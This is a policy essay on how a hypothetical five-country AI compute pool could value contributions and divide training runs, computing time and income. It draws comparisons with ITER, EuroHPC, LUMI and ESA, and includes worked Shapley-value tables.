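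Staff are harder to value. If the pool counted salaries, a Nigerian engineer would earn Nigeria much less credit than a German would earn Germany for the same work. The fusion project ITER, which seven members are building in France, avoids this problem by agreeing on the value of contributions in advance. The members mostly contribute components, each valued in a special unit worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. A member gets the agreed credit for a magnet however much it spends on making it. A pool could set one rate for each grade of researcher and a fixed credit for each finished data centre. Members would then have a reason to keep their costs down, and nobody would need to audit their wages.

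Permission is still the hardest item to price, because it has no market. Suppose the five-country pool spends $2 billion a year, of which D again pays 45 percent, E 25 percent and the others 10 percent each. The table adds each country's payment to the value of its allowance, at three assumed prices for permission to do one run.

| Price of permission for one run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
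| $200 million | 14% | 13% | 13% | 39% | 22% |
| $1 billion | 21% | 19% | 17% | 27% | 16% |
| $3 billion | 27% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 11% |

D contributes nearly three times as much as A at the lowest price, but A contributes 1.5 times as much as D at the highest. This reversal comes entirely from the price, which negotiators would have to make up. If the treaty allows countries to sell allowances, the pool can instead use the market price, averaged over about a year to smooth out jumps. Otherwise, bargaining over the price amounts to bargaining over the division, so members might as well negotiate the division openly.

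### Time on Europe's shared supercomputers

EuroHPC avoids most of these problems by counting only financial contributions. Its 2021 founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lets the European Union pay up to half the cost of the largest machines and up to 35 percent for mid-range ones. The Union gets a share of the computing time equal to its share of the cost. The rest goes to the host country, or to a group of countries that agree on a split among themselves.

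Public-sector researchers compete for the Union's share of computing time through peer review and use it free of charge. Companies with commercial projects pay market prices and can use at most 20 percent of the Union's share, which is a tenth of the total time on a machine for which the Union paid half.

Half of the computing time on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, belongs to EuroHPC. The eleven countries of the LUMI consortium share the other half in proportion to what each paid, and each country distributes its part by its own rules. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, no partner has its own section of the hardware, so everyone's programs run on the whole machine. The director can release time at short notice for emergencies such as a pandemic.

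LUMI's successor for AI, LUMI-AI, should start operating in the second half of 2027. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that Norway is paying €20.4 million of a budget of more than €612 million and will get just over 3 percent of the machine. Even this share will give Norway more computing power than its best national supercomputer. The six partner countries together pay half of the budget, so Norway pays about a fifteenth of that half.

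A pool that divided all its time this way couldn't train a frontier model, because 3 percent of a machine is far too little for a run. It would have to reserve the whole machine for the joint runs first and then divide the remaining time. Suppose the five-country pool has 12,000 H100s and does two 100-day runs a year, which leaves 165 days. If E receives 7 percent of that time, it has the equivalent of about 380 chips all year, which is probably enough to run the finished model for its hospitals.

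Dividing time by financial contribution alone would also disadvantage A, B and C, which would each get 10 percent of the time although the runs depend mainly on their allowances. Peer review might not help them much either, because good applications tend to come from countries that already have strong research groups. The EuroHPC regulation partly addresses this problem. The governing board monitors how much of the Union's time goes to users in each country, and it can adjust the allocation or pay for training.

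The division of computing time can depend heavily on which costs count as contributions. Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the rules for the planned AI gigafactories. The Union may pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must pay at least as much. The Union and these countries each get computing time in proportion to their part of that cost. The private consortium pays for the rest of the equipment and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €4 billion and running it for five years cost €2 billion, the Union would pay at most €680 million. At that maximum, it would get 17 percent of the computing time while paying 11 percent of the total cost.

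The same formula would give a member no computing time for contributing electricity or staff, because these are running costs. A pool with poor members should count costs over the project's whole life.

### Shared results at ITER, returned contracts at ESA

Members of the ITER fusion project pay unequal shares of its cost but receive the same results. Under the 2006 agreement, the European Union covers five elevenths of the construction cost, about 45 percent, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover one eleventh each. The European Union will pay 34 percent of the operating costs, Japan and the United States 13 percent each, and the other four members 10 percent each.

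All seven members of the ITER fusion project may use its inventions for publicly funded fusion research without paying royalties. For commercial power plants, a member that owns an invention must license it to the others on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else, but it may charge. A compute pool could copy this almost directly. Ministries and universities in every member country would use the model and the training methods for free, and companies would pay the same fee wherever they were based.

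Each ITER member wanted its own industry to learn by building difficult parts, not just to receive shared know-how on paper. Six members made superconductor for the same set of magnets. Korea and Europe divided the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and engineers later found that some edges didn't fit well enough to weld and needed repairs. A compute pool that gives each member a piece of the training software could run into similar problems. Data collection, safety tests and translation would be easier to divide.

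The European Space Agency (ESA) goes further and promises its members contracts. It compares what each country pays with what the country's companies earn:

return coefficient = share of contracts / share of contributions.

A country that pays 10 percent of the European Space Agency's (ESA) contributions and wins 8 percent of its contracts has a return coefficient of 0.8. ESA's convention sets a target of 1 and requires the agency to act if a country falls too far behind. Technologically interesting work counts for more in the calculation, so that a country doesn't receive only construction jobs.

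Critics usually object that ESA has to choose some suppliers for their nationality rather than their price or quality. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness says the rule fragments supply chains and duplicates capacity, and recommends phasing it out. The rule's exact cost is unknown because nobody knows what the same satellites would have cost without it. The rule also helps ESA raise money, because governments find it easier to contribute when they know their own companies will get work. In November 2025, ESA's members committed about €22 billion, a record. Without guaranteed contracts, ESA might pay lower prices but receive smaller contributions.

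ESA has been trying a less strict version in some programmes. Companies compete for contracts first, and governments then adjust their contributions to match what their companies won. A compute pool could use this approach for data centres and security work. It wouldn't suit poor members very well, since a country whose companies lost would pay less but gain no expertise. A guaranteed number of research posts would help these members more, and the chief scientist could choose who fills them.

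A return rule for the core training team would be a mistake, because a weak team could ruin a whole training run and use up every member's computing allowance, whereas a weak supplier of satellite parts causes delays and extra costs.

### Four ways to divide two runs

The five-country pool can do two training runs a year. All members can use both resulting models, so a "share of a run" here means a share of what they can't all have, such as the income or a say in what the run is for. The pool could divide these equally, or according to each country's contribution, its need, or how much it adds to the number of runs.

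The last rule is the Shapley value, which is the average number of runs a country adds over all 120 orders in which the five countries could join. If they again join in the order A, C, D, E, B, then C adds the first run, B adds the second, and the others add nothing.

The table's figures for contribution count only allowances. Its figures for need assume that the pool's purpose is to help people without decent medical care, who make up 50 percent of A's population, 80 percent of B's, 30 percent of C's, 5 percent of D's and 10 percent of E's.

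| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Equally | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| By need | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

Dividing the two runs by contribution gives members A to E 32, 27, 25, 9 and 7 percent. Dividing them equally gives each member 20 percent, which is almost three times E's share by contribution and much less than A's. Dividing by need strongly favours B and gives D and E almost nothing. If D and E also paid most of the costs, they would be making a gift to the other members, which they may be willing to do, but probably not every year.

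The Shapley value gives E 77 percent more than a split by contribution would. Most of E's share comes from the second run, which needs all five countries, so each gets 0.2 of a run. E gets the other 0.033 because A and D need E to do a run without B and C. B and C receive the same amount, although B contributes more, because they add runs in the same situations.

A division that looks reasonable can still give some members a motive to leave. Under the contribution rule, A, D and E together get 0.96 of a run, though they could do a full run without the others. Under equal division, A and B together get 0.8, though they could also do a full run themselves. Even the Shapley value gives B and C together 0.97, slightly less than the run they could do themselves. One division that avoids this gives A 0.56, B and C 0.5 each, and D and E 0.22 each, so every group that could do a run on its own gets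 at least one run's worth.

If a run needs 5.4 percent of the cap instead of 5, the members can do only one, because two would take 10.8 percent and they have 10.6. Any two of A, B and C can still do that run without the others, but A, D and E, with 5.1 percent between them, no longer can.

| Rule, with one run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
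| Equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| By need | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

D and E's shares drop to zero under the Shapley rule, although they contribute as much as before. No division would now keep everyone in the pool. If A, B and C get a third each, A and B can leave and take half each. C can then offer A more than half to come back, B can outbid C, and so on. The pool would have to rely on contracts that bind its members for several years. It helps if all members get full use of the model, because A and B then have less to gain by pushing C out.

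### Should bargaining power count?

The best argument for the Shapley value is that it measures how much each country's participation adds. It is the only rule that distributes all the runs, gives equal shares to countries that add the same amount, gives nothing to a country that never adds anything, and yields consistent results when two projects are combined. E's allowance is worth very little alone, but without it the others would lose half their output, so E could fairly ask for a share of the output it makes possible.

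The philosopher David Gauthier gave this kind of reasoning a broader defence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that a just division is what rational people would agree on when each compares the deal with what they could have without it, provided nobody improved their starting position by harming the others. John Rawls had rejected this approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that a division based on how much each side can threaten the other doesn't even count as a conception of justice.

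The example supports Rawls, at least for a pool whose members start from equal claims per person. An 8 percent rise in the computing a run needs takes away everything E had, even though E's people and their claims haven't changed. E's earlier strong position was just as accidental. If the other four could buy the missing 0.1 percent of the cap from another country, E's Shapley value would fall from 0.233 to 0.033. A fair share shouldn't depend so heavily on whether an unrelated country is selling.

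Bargaining power still limits what a pool can do, because members with better offers would leave if the division ignored it completely, and the poorest would suffer most if the pool then collapsed. Negotiators could choose a rule on other grounds and then check that every group able to do a run alone gets at least as much as it could achieve that way. In the example with two runs, this would give B and C slightly less than the contribution rule does, and A, D and E slightly more.

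The pool also doesn't have to use the same rule for computing time, models and income. For income, it could first repay those who put in money and then divide the rest by allowance. If it spent $2 billion of their money in a year and earned $3 billion, it would repay the $2 billion and divide the remaining $1 billion by allowance.

| Income, in millions of dollars | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
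| Money paid in | 200 | 200 | 200 | 900 | 500 |
| Received, if divided by money only | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,350 | 750 |
| Received, if divided by allowance only | 962 | 821 | 736 | 283 | 198 |
| Received, if costs are repaid first | 521 | 474 | 445 | 994 | 566 |

If income were divided by allowance alone, D would lose more than $600 million and never invest again. Dividing it only by the money each country put in would give A a gain of just $100 million, even though the project depends on A's permission more than any other country's. If the money invested is repaid first, every country makes a profit and A makes the largest. The computing time left after the training runs could be divided by a different rule, with a minimum for each country and extra time for hospitals and schools in the poorest ones.

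### Countries outside the pool

Countries outside the pool still have their own allowances, which they can sell or take to another pool. They have no claim to the profit from other countries' allowances. But a pool can let them use its model at little cost to itself, and it may want their cooperation, for example in catching thieves or enforcing the cap.

The article by Clare, Manning and Dennis summarises a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In that report, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) say that countries with advanced AI can share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

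Resources include chips, data and training for researchers. Chips are of little use without people who can program them. A pool could give outsiders time in its data centres through the cloud, which avoids shipping hardware, and could withdraw that time whenever it liked. Being able to withdraw access protects the pool against misuse, but also lets it put pressure on recipients.

Access to the model is simpler to divide, but it only helps people who can get online. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent of people used the internet in 2023. Charging poor countries less also invites cheating, because customers in rich countries can disguise their location. A pool could avoid much of this by dealing with health ministries and school systems instead of individual subscribers.

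Money is the most flexible option but probably also the least dependable. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid. One alternative is the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high threshold. A pool could write such a promise into its founding treaty, before anyone knows how large the profits will be.

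Forethought's plan for a US-led project is more specific. It would reserve 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing and give them cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty.

Half of the reserved equity goes to countries in equal parts, which matters a great deal for very small states. If the project paid out $100 billion a year and all 193 UN members qualified, India would receive about $920 million, or 62 cents per person, while Nauru would receive $26 million, or more than $2,000 per person. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether benefits should go to states equally, by population, or to the least developed first. This example suggests keeping the equal part well below half, perhaps just large enough to pay for a small country's experts and administration.

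Forethought's plan would also give outsiders little protection. Members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, so an outsider could lose its income through a decision it had no part in. An independent panel would be a better judge, particularly if a country could appeal before the payments stopped.

If a pool did pay outsiders regularly, it could learn from existing aid funds. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine of them, including the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Green Climate Fund. It recommends that no donor hold more than 20 percent of the votes, that donors commit money for three to five years at a time, and that the fund keep a year of payments in reserve. It presents these recommendations as hypotheses because nobody has yet tested them on AI.

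### How unfair division shows early

Unused computing time is probably the first sign. If E is entitled to 7 percent of the spare time and uses 2 percent, it may not need more, or it may lack people who know how to use the machine. Zachariadis and colleagues describe how newcomers to British research computing struggle with multiple accounts, long applications and unfamiliar software, even though the time is available.

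DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, takes back unused time at the end of each quarter. It also reviews small projects that use less than half of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80 percent. A compute pool should hold similar reviews, as long as they lead to help for members that underuse their shares. Expiry is riskier because the unused time would tend to go to members with large research groups, and it would then look as if poor members never needed it. The pool could let poor members lend unused hours to others and get the hours back later.

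Priority for the host's companies is harder to detect, because every member may receive its full hours even if the host's jobs start at once and everyone else's wait until the weekend. The pool should publish waiting times for each member, separately for urgent and ordinary work, since an average for the whole machine would hide differences between members.

A host has a legitimate reason to protect its own users from too many outside jobs. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two computing centres, one busy and one mostly idle. Without transfers between them, jobs waited 128 minutes on average. When each job went wherever it would finish first, the average wait fell to 4 minutes, but thousands of jobs also moved from the idle centre to the busy one. When a centre accepted outside jobs only if it had spare capacity, the average wait was 9 minutes. The study didn't measure how local users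 fared, but the result suggests that a host can protect them without making others wait much longer. A host that insists on far more priority for its own users than this is probably using its position to favour its own companies.

Fees can exclude poor members even if they have a formal right to take part. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through a programming interface cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was 9 percent of monthly economic output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen a lot since then, but a pool that charged every hospital the same commercial rate would still mainly serve the rich ones. EuroHPC's free access for public users is a better approach. The pool would have to recover the cost of free access from commercial customers or members' contributions. It should settle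 this before the first training run, while richer members still need poorer members' computing allowances.
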